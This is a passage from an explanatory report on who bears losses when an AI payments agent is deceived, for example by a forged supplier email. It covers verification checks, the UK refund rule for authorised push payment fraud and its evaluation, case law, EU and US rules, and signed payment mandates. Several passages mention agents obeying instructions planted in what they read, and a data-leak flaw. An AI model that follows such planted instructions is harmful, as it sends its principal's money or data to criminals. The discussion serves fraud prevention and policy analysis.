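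An employee may have more information than either model, but often sees only the agent's summary. The prompt might ask for approval to pay £8,400 into the supplier's account on record for an invoice that is due. The request is accurate, and a sensible employee would approve it. The agent leaves out that the account number is new because it doesn't treat that as a problem, not because it is trying to hide it.

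The company could improve the prompt by having software, rather than the agent, write part of it. A monitor that tracks where information came from could add that the account number changed three weeks ago because of an outside email, and that nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier. That would give the employee a reason to call the supplier. Prompts should also be rare enough that people read them. With 200 changes of bank details and 20,000 invoices a year, a prompt for each change would appear about four times a week, compared with nearly 400 times for a prompt on each payment.

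### Checks that bring new evidence

The frictions differ mainly in whether they give the decision-maker information that the deceiver did not supply.

| Friction | New evidence about the account | What the criminal needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning or a pause | None | A victim who stays convinced |
| Asking the agent again | None | The same email |
| A fresh model | None, if it sees only the same record | A lie that fits the agent's task |
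| An employee who reads the agent's summary | Only what the employee happens to know | A plausible change of details |
| A name check | The name held by the receiving firm | An account in a matching name, or a false reason to change the name |
| A call to the supplier's known number | The supplier's own answer | Control of the supplier's phone, or help from someone there |

A call to a known number is an out-of-band check, meaning confirmation through a channel the attacker does not control. The number has to come from a source the attacker could not have altered, such as the original contract. A number in the email is useless, and so is one in the supplier's record if the agent can edit that record. Replying to the email is no better, because the attacker may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

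The company must also protect the result of the call, because a criminal can forge a note or an email telling the agent that a change is confirmed. The employee who makes the call should record the answer in a system that the agent can read but not change, and the payment software should refuse any new account number without such a record. An action-level check can then enforce the confirmation requirement very reliably.

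The best time to call is when the request to change the details arrives. In the example, the next invoice is not due for several weeks, so the company can wait for an answer without paying anyone late. If it calls only when the invoice is due, it may delay payment to an honest supplier, and an employee under pressure may skip the call.

Software can take over part of this work. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with small businesses in Nigeria that tested anti-fraud lessons and a tool for authenticating messages from a digital platform. The lessons improved participants' knowledge and, when well timed, increased their trust in digital financial services. Unlike the lessons, such a tool spares recipients from having to judge whether a message looks genuine. But it works only for senders who have joined the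 scheme, and like a digital signature it cannot show that the contents are true.

Calling the supplier does not help when the payee is malicious, because the fraudulent firm will confirm its own account number. The company then needs internal evidence, such as a purchase order that predates the invoice and confirmation from the warehouse that the goods arrived. If delivery is due months after payment, as with a deposit on a machine that does not exist, that evidence will not be available in time, and the company can only investigate the seller or limit how much it pays in advance.

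## What changed when UK banks had to refund victims

Since October 7, 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most consumers who lose money to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and the firm that received the money pays half of the refund. Losses from scams that victims report quickly fell by about a fifth over the following year. The rule probably caused part of that fall, but how much is unknown. Its clearest effect was that receiving firms began checking much more closely who was using their accounts.

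### The rule and the voluntary code before it

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wrote the rule for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England applies similar terms to CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. A victim claims from the sending firm, which has two hours to notify the receiving firm and normally five business days to pay the refund. The sending firm can pause the five-day deadline to gather information, but must close the claim within 35 business days. It then recovers half the refund from the receiving firm. The limit is £85,000 per claim, which covers more than 99% of refundable claims, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100.

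A firm may refuse to refund a customer who, through gross negligence, ignored a clear warning, reported the scam late, didn't answer reasonable questions about the claim, or refused to involve the police. Neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies to people whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between accounts the customer controls, transfers within one firm, or disputes about poor goods or work.

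Before the rule, firms could join a voluntary code, which began in May 2019. Members handled about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. Frontier Economics reports that in 2023 members refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses, compared with 17% at other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The code put the cost on the sending firm, so a receiving firm could handle large amounts of stolen money without paying for any of it.

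| Firm | Usual share of a refund before the rule | Share under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm in the code | All | Half |
| Sending firm outside the code | None | Half |
| Receiving firm | None | Half |

The rule therefore gave every firm a new reason to stop incoming scams. It created a strong new incentive to stop outgoing scams only at firms that had not joined the code. Code members now paid half of a refund they had previously paid in full, so their incentive to stop outgoing scams may have weakened.

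### The fall in losses

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments, along with 15 survey responses and 25 interviews. It compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025, and treated the nine months in between as a transition because the regulator had published the final details in December 2023 and firms were already preparing.

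Scam losses peak every summer, so a plain comparison of the two averages could mislead. Frontier Economics instead fitted a regression to the monthly losses $Y_t$:

$$Y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 P_t + \sum_{m=\text{June}}^{\text{Sept}} \gamma_m M_{m,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $T_t$ is 1 during the transition and 0 otherwise, $P_t$ is 1 from October 2024, and each $M_{m,t}$ is 1 in one of the four summer months. The remaining variation is $\varepsilon_t$. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much monthly losses changed after the rule began, allowing for the season. The estimate is minus £6.1 million a month, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices of transition period and seasonal adjustment gave falls of £5.5 million to £7.7 million a month.

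Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so the fall was not caused by people making fewer payments. The number of scam payments fell less, by 12%, and in June 2025 it rose above its 2023 peak. Most of that increase came from purchase scams, which tend to involve small sums.

### What firms did about incoming money

Firms told Frontier Economics about new systems for monitoring incoming payments and finding mule accounts. Some firms froze suspicious money on arrival or traced it to a second layer of mule accounts. Others vetted new customers more strictly and turned away those who looked too risky. Several bought outside help, including information from people who pose as victims to draw out scammers.

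One firm that Frontier Economics interviewed had been outside the code and expected the rule to raise its losses from a small amount to between £15 million and £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm added new detection models, a way to hold suspicious payments, and better monitoring of incoming money. It called the financial risk "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses turned out to be about half its own forecast, which may have been too high.

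The other firm, a large bank, had belonged to the code. It said the rule had not changed its plans for outgoing payments, because it already had a financial reason to stop scams there. But the equal split made it easier to win approval for work on incoming payments. Without the rule, the bank would not have started a major project on mule accounts while another large program was under way.

Firms also improved their outgoing controls. One bank's app now shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, an out-of-band check that takes no effort from staff. This check and new detection rules contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams by people posing as the bank.

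Frontier Economics estimates that the rule and the related publication of fraud data cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, of which £31 million to £42 million went on prevention. The estimate scales up answers from 17 firms, some of which could not easily separate these costs from spending they would have made anyway. Firms paid the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. The effect on individual firms ranged from a saving of £14 million a year to an extra cost of £18 million.

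### How much of the fall the rule caused

The rule applied to all firms at once, so there are no unaffected firms to compare them with. In the same month, the regulator also extended name checks to more firms, and the law allowing longer payment holds took effect.

Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. If the rule worked by making fraud expensive, the firms with the most fraud should have improved the most, and they did:

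| Change in scam value relative to all payments | Five firms with the highest earlier rates | Five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming | Down 52% to 94% | Down by at most 23%, and at some firms not at all |
| Outgoing | Down 43% to 88% | Between down 36% and up 64% |

However, the worst firms might have improved without the rule. A firm can be among the worst five in a nine-month period partly through bad luck, for example because a gang has found a gap in its checks, and its rate will then tend to fall. Chance would also make some of the best firms look worse later, as happened with outgoing scams. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain why the rates at all five of the worst receiving firms fell by more than half. But those firms also had the most room to improve, and some were under pressure from regulators for other reasons.

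Losses were also falling before the rule began. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts them at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. Firms may already have been preparing for the rule. But the 14 largest banking groups had reported a 12% fall between 2022 and 2023, and at least some of that probably happened too early to be the result of such preparation.

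Losses from unauthorized remote banking fraud, in which criminals get into an account themselves, fell 32%, from £152 million in 2023 to £104 million in 2025, with no new refund rule. This is another reason to be cautious about crediting the refund rule for changes in the fraud it covers. Banks may have been getting better at stopping fraud generally, or criminals may have been moving to other methods.

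Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative because APP fraud might have grown without the rule as online payments increased and criminals gained better AI tools. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it would have grown.

The interviews are better evidence of the rule's effect than the overall fall is. Firms that had belonged to the code tended to say that their outgoing controls continued existing plans, but that the rule had strengthened the case for incoming controls, for which their liability was new. A general improvement in fraud prevention would not produce that difference. Firms may misremember their reasons, but several said they wanted to avoid paying refunds as well as to protect their customers, and protecting customers alone would have been a more flattering answer. The rule therefore probably caused a good part of the fall in incoming fraud at the worst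 firms. The evidence does not support attributing the whole £73 million to it, although the PSR does so in its statement on the evaluation.

The estimate also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report. The scams it includes made up 80% of the reported value in 2023. Many of the excluded scams are investment scams, which accounted for 29% of losses in April 2023. The rule's effect on these will become clear only as more victims report them.

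### Why UK Finance shows losses rising

UK Finance reports that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. Much of its disagreement with Frontier Economics comes from how the two date a scam. If a victim pays a fake investment fund in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025, and the bank closes the claim a month later, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025. Frontier Economics dates scams by payment, which puts this one in March 2024, but its main estimate omits the loss because the victim took more than six months to report it.

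To check this explanation, Frontier Economics regrouped its data by claim date. On that basis, losses rose 20% between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, while UK Finance's figures without investment scams rose 21%. The two sources therefore seem to cover the same fraud.

The check does not fully resolve the conflict. The series that rose 21% excludes investment scams, so late reports of those scams cannot explain the rise. Victims also report romance scams late, which may explain some of it. The two figures also cover different periods. The 21% fall is an average over the rule's first year, while the rise compares the second half of 2023 with the second half of 2025. Losses may have dropped when the rule began and started to climb again during 2025.

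The evaluation shows that losses fell in the first year, but neither it nor more recent figures establish whether they have stayed lower. The PSR (2026) refund dashboard, updated in July, shows that firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. But they closed about 58,400 refundable claims, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Refunds would also have risen somewhat anyway, because the dashboard covers only payments made since the rule began, and claims for scams that take longer to discover are added gradually.

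### Refund rates of 65%, 88% and 97%

Three figures for the share of losses that victims get back are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Refund rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Refunds as a share of all confirmed APP losses, January to September 2025 | Frontier Economics |
| 88% | Refunds as a share of the value of claims that firms accepted at least in part, October 2024 to March 2026 | PSR dashboard |
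| 97% | Refunds for claims "in-scope of the policy", with no formula given | PSR statement |

The 65% includes losses that victims could not recover under the rule, such as amounts above the limit and, at most firms, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The 88% excludes claims that firms rejected entirely. According to the PSR, consumers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 were refundable, so the rate excludes nearly a third of claims. The 65% and 88% are compatible if accepted claims make up about 74% of confirmed losses, since 88% of 74% is 65%. The statement does not explain the 97%, which may be a share of claims rather than of money, or may exclude the £100 deduction and amounts above the limit.

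After the rule took effect, scam victims got back 65% of their losses overall. Frontier Economics puts the earlier rate at 54%. The rate roughly doubled at firms outside the code, from 16% to 35%, and rose from 64% to 73% among code members.

The improvement looks smaller in UK Finance's data, where the rate for personal accounts was 68% in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. It rose after the rule but remained below its 2023 level. Frontier Economics suggests that the difference arises partly because UK Finance includes transfers within a single firm and treats cryptocurrency scams and recovered money differently. The dashboard sets its 88% beside UK Finance's 61% for 2024 with a warning that the comparison is only indicative, so the gap of 27 percentage points does not measure the rule's effect.

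Refund rates also varied widely between banks, from 21% to 94% of confirmed losses, although differences in record-keeping account for some of the gap. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, and the regulator has said its proposals will aim to make firms apply the rule more consistently.

### Fraud that moved elsewhere

The rule may have led some criminals to switch to international payments, which it does not cover. Stricter checks on UK accounts would give them a reason to use foreign ones. Annual losses from international APP scams on personal accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing is consistent with such a switch, but Frontier Economics could not determine how much of the rise the rule caused.

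Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from an estimated £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The rule is a less convincing explanation for this increase, because the growth began before the regulator had settled the final details and the losses fell slightly once the rule was in force. Many firms also include these payments in their APP totals, so adding the whole increase to the cost of the rule would count much of it twice.

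Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought that criminals had moved at least some of their activity. One compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when someone squeezes it. If the rule caused the entire rise in international scams, it may have cost more than it saved:

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams reported within six months | +73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
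| Net benefit before adjustments | +17 to +29 |
| Assumed fall in scams reported later | +18 |
| Rise in international scams | −39 |
| Net benefit after adjustments | −4 to +8 |

The result depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test. The £18 million is based on the assumption that slowly reported scams fell as much as the others. Without that £18 million, and with all the international scams still counted against the rule, the net result would be a loss of £10 million to £22 million. The table also treats the whole £73 million fall as an effect of the rule. Before the two adjustments, the rule would need to have caused 60% to 77% of that fall to cover the firms' costs.

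Frontier Economics nevertheless thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because it expects fraud would otherwise have grown. The table also leaves out the distress avoided because there were fewer victims, and the inconvenience to honest customers whose payments firms delayed. Counting only money, the first year ended near break-even or with a modest net gain.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

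Before the rule began, some people predicted that refunds would create moral hazard, making customers careless because someone else would bear their losses. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer has any reason to check the seller.

The dashboard shows little sign of this. Firms refused 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. But a low refusal rate is weak evidence that customers are careful, because firms can refuse only for gross negligence. One firm said it had never used the exception because the threshold was so high, while another used it to refuse 28% of claims by value. Firms that do use it most often cite the customer's failure to provide information after the scam, which has nothing to do with how careful the customer was when paying.

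Low awareness of the rule is a better argument against moral hazard. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and people who don't know about refunds can't take more risks because of them. This effect may not last, since 53% of people in the same survey who had already received a refund were confident of getting another, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. Repeat claims have been rising, but they were rising before the rule and have not sped up since.

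Payments in purchase scams have risen by more than 10% since the rule began. Customers may have become less careful, which would probably show first in small purchases, where checking the seller can seem not worth the effort. But the rise may also have happened because criminals turned to small scams, which banks rarely stop.

Some customers may also invent scams to claim refunds. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter at the 18 firms that provided data, but the whole increase came from one group of firms. Firms rejected only 0.2% of claims as false, though they say it is hard to prove a claim false within the deadline.

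### Who had a reason to look

Before the rule, a sending firm that had signed the code paid the refund, even though it often had weaker evidence of the fraud than the receiving firm. The receiving firm could see the signs of a mule account but lost nothing by ignoring them. The rule split the refund equally between the two firms, which gave the receiving firm a reason to use the information it already had.

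Online platforms and phone companies carry the false advertisements, messages and calls that start most scams, but pay no part of the refunds. This puts them in much the same position that receiving firms used to be in. According to figures that Frontier Economics cites, 69% of APP cases and 30% of losses start on online platforms, while calls and texts account for 12% of cases and 31% of losses. UK Finance, which represents the banks that currently pay, wants these companies to contribute. It has a financial interest in this, but it also has some evidence that platforms could do more. When it shared intelligence with one major platform, detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30%.

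The new controls may also help victims the rule does not cover, such as a larger company whose agent pays a forged invoice. A receiving firm can spot a mule account whether a consumer, a company or an agent has paid into it. Losses from invoice and mandate scams, which fall mostly on businesses, reached a record low in 2025. Better monitoring of receiving accounts and the spread of name checks may have contributed.

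## Who bears the loss when an agent was deceived

When a deceived agent pays a criminal, the company that deployed it will usually bear the loss under current UK and US law, because the payment counts as authorized. Refund schemes for scam victims offer little help, since most cover only consumers or very small businesses, and lawmakers designed them for deceived people rather than software. UK regulators and law firms began to discuss changes in 2026, but the UK has not settled on any.

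### Consent obtained by a lie

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) is the leading decision on payments that a customer was tricked into ordering. In 2018 criminals posing as fraud investigators convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were in danger, and she had Barclays send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. She argued that the bank should have refused to make the payments because it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

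The court held unanimously that the bank owed her no such duty. A bank must promptly carry out a valid order from a customer whose account is in credit, whether or not the payment is wise. Her lawyers argued that the order did not reflect what she really intended, since she thought she was moving the money to safety. The court replied that an intention is still real when it rests on a mistaken belief, even one caused by someone else's lie. The fraud gave her a claim against the criminals but did not cancel her order to the bank. The court left it to Parliament and regulators to decide whether banks should refund such losses.

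UK payment regulations make the same distinction. A bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, but the regulations do not require a refund for a payment the customer authorized. The refund rule for authorised push payment (APP) fraud is an exception.

### Orders given by an agent

Much of the judgment deals with agents in the older legal sense, meaning people who act for someone else. Mrs. Philipp relied on *Quincecare*, a case in which a company's chairman had ordered payments to defraud it. Under the rule named after that case, a bank must not follow an agent's order without inquiry if it has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is defrauding the customer. The Supreme Court kept the rule but gave a new reason for it:

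1. An agent has authority only to act honestly and in the principal's interests, because nobody would knowingly authorize an agent to rob them. A dishonest agent therefore has no actual authority.
2. The bank can usually still rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal has led others to believe that the agent may act.
3. Apparent authority fails if a reasonable banker would have made inquiries and the bank made none. The bank then cannot charge an unauthorized payment to the customer's account.

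Fountain Court (2026), a set of barristers' chambers, points out that this departs from *Quincecare*, where the judge assumed the dishonest chairman's order was valid.

A deceived agent, unlike a dishonest one, probably still has authority to act. The accounts agent that pays £8,400 into a fraudulent account believes the supplier has changed banks and is trying to serve the company. But an AI model is not a legal person, so a court might instead treat it as the company's tool. The company would then have given the order itself, as Mrs. Philipp did, and would lose for the same reason.

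The company has a better argument when the agent obeyed a planted instruction. An agent that follows a stranger's instruction is no longer pursuing the company's interests, so the company could argue that the agent had no actual authority. The bank would answer that the company had connected the agent to the account and that the order the bank received looked normal. The bank would probably win unless it had ignored signs that something was wrong. This analysis extends the Supreme Court's reasoning to software, which the Court was not considering, so it is not settled law.

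The judgment leaves companies two possible ways to protect themselves, and one is to negotiate with their bank. Barclays's terms gave it a right to refuse payments it reasonably linked to fraud, but no duty to do so, and the court said a bank could agree to such a duty. A company could therefore ask its bank for a term requiring it to call a named employee before making any payment to a new account.

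The other depends on what the bank knows and the customer does not. The court suggested that a bank might have to alert its customer before paying if, for example, the police had told it of a fraud. This did not help Mrs. Philipp, because she already knew the amounts and destinations that she thought should have worried the bank. People at a company may know much less about a payment their agent makes. If only the agent reads the result of a name check, nobody at the company learns of a mismatch. But a court might decide that the company knows whatever its agent has read.

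### US law

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers, which are transfers that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave account access to, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A consumer who gives an agent their login would therefore probably bear the loss, although a court might first have to decide whether software counts as a "person".

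Businesses come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A business is bound by payment orders it authorized, and often by unauthorized ones if the bank accepted them in good faith after following an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. A deceived agent using the company's own credentials would pass such a procedure, so the company's position is at least as weak as in the UK.

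Congress has been working on payment fraud, though not specifically on agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a package of bills that would give banks more flexibility to combat payment fraud. Lawmakers had clashed over whether federal standards should replace state standards.

### Four schemes for sharing scam losses

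Jones and colleagues list Singapore, the UK and Australia among the countries with national frameworks for authorized payment fraud. The EU is close to adopting its own rules. The four schemes differ in who has to pay and whether anyone has to be at fault.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Losses it covers | Who pays | Duties beyond payment firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK refund rule | In force since October 2024 | Authorized payments by consumers, very small businesses and eligible charities | Sending and receiving firms, half each | None |
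| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | In force since December 2024 | Unauthorized payments after certain phishing scams | A bank or phone company that broke a listed duty, otherwise the victim | Phone companies |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Act passed in February 2025; duties bind a sector once the government designates it | Scam losses of consumers and small businesses | Businesses that broke their duties | Phone companies and digital platforms, if designated |
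| EU Payment Services Regulation | Final vote listed for December 14 | Consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank | The victim's bank, which can sometimes recover from a platform | Online platforms, phone and internet companies |

Singapore's framework assigns the loss in a fixed order. The bank pays the whole loss if it broke one of its duties, such as sending alerts about outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. Each duty is specific enough to check quickly. However, the framework excludes payments that victims authorized themselves, so it would not cover the forged supplier email case.

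Australia's law requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and to run a complaints process. It extends further beyond banks than the UK rule, but a victim gets compensation only if a business failed in its duties. Such a failure can be hard to show when the evidence is spread across a bank, a phone company and a social network.

The EU text is close to final adoption. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1. It would apply 21 months after entering into force. A bank would have 15 business days to refund a consumer deceived by someone posing as that bank, or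 to explain why it refuses. The bank would have to prove any claim that the consumer was grossly negligent. The refund would not cover a scam by a criminal posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser, so it would not cover one by someone posing as a supplier either.

A second provision could matter more for agents. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* states that a transaction a fraudster "initiates or changes" will count as unauthorized, which makes the payment firm liable for the full amount. If an agent sends money because of a planted instruction, the customer might argue that the fraudster initiated the payment through the agent. That argument is much weaker if the fraudster only told a lie and the agent decided to pay. Who bears the loss could then depend on whether the agent was deceived by an instruction or by a false fact, and someone would have to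 establish which it was.

None of the four schemes would clearly refund the larger company in the supplier example. Even a business small enough for the UK rule might have trouble, because that rule covers a deceived payer, and here the criminal deceived the agent. The owner may never have heard of the payment. A bank could argue that the ordinary refund does not apply because the payment was authorized, and that the scam refund does not apply because nobody deceived the payer. The owner could reply that the business meant to pay its supplier and that the agent's false belief should count as the business's own. The owner's reading seems fairer, but a regulator would have to confirm it.

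### What each of the five parties could have seen

Under one common principle in the economics of law, a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, who may not be the party that pays now. Five parties had some chance to prevent the £8,400 loss: the company that used the agent, the agent's developer, the two payment firms, and the provider that carried the forged email.

| Party | What it could see | What it could do, and the cost | What it could not know |
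|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The email, the old account number and the phone number on the contract | Call the supplier: a few minutes of staff time for each of 200 changes a year | Little, once it has called |
| The developer | Every step of the run, if it hosts the agent | Flag numbers that come from outside emails: built once, then some delay and false alarms | Whether the supplier had really moved |
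| The sending firm | The amount, the name-check result and the lack of earlier payments to the account | Report a mismatch automatically, or hold the payment: cheap for the first, staff time and delay for the second | What the email said |
| The receiving firm | Who opened the account, when, and how quickly money leaves it | Vet customers and freeze suspicious money: delays for honest account holders | What the payer had been told |
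| The email provider | The sender's address, similar emails to other companies, and strange logins to the supplier's mailbox | Filter or label the message: cheap per email, but some honest mail goes missing | Where the supplier banks |

The company can prevent this fraud most cheaply. On the earlier assumptions, a call is worth about £76, so 200 calls would save about £15,100 a year. If each took £10 of staff time, they would cost £2,000. Refunding the company in full would weaken its reason to make the calls. This moral hazard argument from the previous section is stronger here because a company can write a procedure for its staff in advance, while a frightened consumer has to resist a criminal on the phone.

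But employees can call only if they know that the account number has changed. If the developer's product edits supplier records without telling anyone, or has no way to lock them, the developer has removed the company's best defense, so it would be reasonable for the developer to bear some of the loss. Also, if 1,000 companies used the same agent and the same email deceived every copy, they would lose £8.4 million in total, and only the developer could fix the weakness for all of them at once.

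The case for charging the receiving firm applies whoever the payer was, because the firm has evidence about the account that no one else has. In the UK, receiving firms began to use such evidence more once they had to pay half of each refund. But if the criminal's account was new and the £8,400 was the first payment into it, even a careful firm might have noticed little. The sending firm has the weakest evidence of the five, apart from the name check. The EU text has a narrow rule for that check, under which a bank that applies it wrongly must refund the payment.

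Platforms are the most disputed addition. Under the EU deal, a platform owes money to a payment firm that has refunded a victim only if someone reported the fraudulent content to the platform and the platform failed to remove it. This could work for an advertisement that thousands of people see, but not for a private email, which nobody is likely to report before the payment. The technology industry objects even to this limited liability. The trade group CCIA Europe says the deal favors banks and phone companies and makes it easier for fraudsters to continue, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new Payment Services Regulation*. The European Commission has also accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

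### Proposals for agent payments

The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, open from July to October 2026, acknowledges that current payment rules predate AI. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and "liability for unauthorised payment transactions" need updating for agents. The liability question is too narrow to help the victim of the supplier fraud if, as seems likely, that payment was authorized, because new rules on who pays for unauthorized transactions would not apply to it.

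Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who lists liability for "erroneous or fraudulent transactions" among the biggest issues. She also says that relying on a human to approve every action is probably unrealistic.

The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that regulators may split authorization into two stages. They would ask first whether the user authorized the agent to act within certain limits, such as £100 a month, and then whether each payment stayed within them. The developer or other business that deploys the agent might bear some responsibility for the second stage. This would help when an agent overspends, but not in the case of the forged email. The £8,400 payment was within the company's limits, so the second stage, an action-level check made after the loss, would miss the deception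 just as the earlier check did.

The firm therefore thinks the APP refund rule will probably need to cover agents manipulated through planted instructions or deceptive product listings. It suggests that the developer might be responsible if the weakness was in the agent's software. Another law firm, Freshfields, also uses the APP rule as an analogy in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), but warns that banks' exposure could be significant because agents can authorize so many payments so quickly. It advises banks to agree on risk-sharing contracts with developers while the rules remain unclear.

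Another objection to copying the APP rule is that it makes payment firms pay for a deception they often cannot see. Faulkner (2026), who runs the fraud-detection company Darwinium, writes in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the banks the company works with can't reliably tell a customer from that customer's agent. A bank that cannot identify agent payments cannot price their risk or apply special checks to them. The rule also charges nothing to the developer, who has more control than payment firms over how easily the agent is deceived.

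Fraud specialists disagree about who should pay when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong. In Darwinium's survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 39% would hold the AI provider responsible, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. Respondents who work for banks have an obvious reason to prefer the AI provider, so the survey is better evidence that specialists disagree than it is of who should pay.

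Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that neither users nor providers should bear every loss. If users bore the loss from every payment that was technically permitted, they would have little reason to trust agents. If providers bore the loss from every unexpected result, useful products might become too expensive to offer. Ashfords would instead consider how good the permissions and safeguards were and how each party behaved. That approach fits the supplier example well, but it takes longer than a fixed split, and small victims may not be able to afford a dispute. A workable compromise might be to refund consumers and the smallest businesses quickly, then have the payment firms and the developer divide the loss according to fault. Larger companies could negotiate their terms in advance.

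Contracts alone could leave gaps, since each business in the chain can describe itself as only a technical intermediary. Direct regulation of developers would not necessarily close those gaps either. European regulators signaled in December that the Digital Operational Resilience Act might reach specialist AI companies (PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026)). That law is meant to keep financial services running safely through technical failures and attacks, and does not entitle scam victims to a refund.

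### What a signed mandate can prove

Payment and technology companies are developing systems that could partly resolve disputes about consent. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records a user's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate states what the user wants and the limits on the purchase, and a cart mandate lists the exact goods and price. A user who is present signs the cart mandate, while one who will be away signs the intent mandate in advance, allowing the agent to complete a purchase that meets its conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

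Card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, have related schemes. As Freshfields describes them, the network replaces the card number with a token that only the agent can use, and the consumer sets limits on spending and use. A copied token is therefore much less useful to a thief than a copied card number.

AP2 started with shopping, but a company could sign a similar mandate for its accounts agent, allowing payments of up to £10,000 to suppliers on record. A dispute over the £8,400 would then go as follows:

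| Question | What the signed record shows |
|---|---|
| Did the company set these limits? | Yes, unless someone stole its signing key |
| Did anyone alter them later? | No, or the signature would fail |
| Was the payment within them? | Yes |
| Did the account belong to the supplier? | Nothing |
| Why did the agent believe that it did? | Nothing |

The mandate would settle the first three questions but not the last two. A valid signature shows what the company permitted. The deception happened later, when the agent read the email and filled in the account number. A dishonest seller can even sign a cart that accurately lists a machine and its price, then never deliver the machine.

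Writing the supplier's account number into the mandate would stop the payment, as would a list of approved accounts, but an employee would still have to decide when to sign a new mandate. Mandates would usefully make that decision explicit, but they wouldn't provide the evidence needed to make it.

A payment mandate could make the company's legal position worse when its agent is deceived. The mandate helps the company show that a payment was unauthorized if the agent exceeded its limits, but gives the bank strong proof of consent if a deceived agent stayed within them. To show deception, the company would need the agent's trajectory. Ashfords recommends keeping the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and the reason it did or did not ask for confirmation. These logs may reveal a customer's finances or business relationships,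 so they need protection. If the developer holds the log and might be liable, the rules should require it to hand over the relevant part.

### Leaked data and deleted files

Splitting the loss between the sending and receiving firms works for payments because a payment has a regulated business at each end and a definite amount. A leaked file may go to a server that the attacker controls, and a deleted file has no recipient, so there is no receiving firm to share the loss or to freeze and return what was taken. The damage is also harder to measure, and a leak may mainly harm the people whose data the company held rather than the company itself.

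This leaves mainly the company and the developer to bear the loss. Under data protection law, primary liability normally falls on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Freshfields notes that giving the work to an agent does not remove this responsibility. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, can become liable as a controller if it acts outside its authority. If a developer's hosted agent followed a planted instruction and sent files to a stranger, the company might argue that the developer had become liable in this way. The developer would reply that the attacker had caused the disclosure.

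The easiest precautions against deletion and leaks also differ from those for payments. A company can recover deleted files if it keeps backups that its agent can't change, so it has a weak claim for files it could easily have backed up. A leak can't be reversed, and the company may be unable to prevent one if the weakness is inside the product. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw that Microsoft had to fix. If criminals had used it before the patch, the argument for making the developer bear the loss would have been much stronger than in the supplier fraud, which the company could probably have prevented with a phone call.
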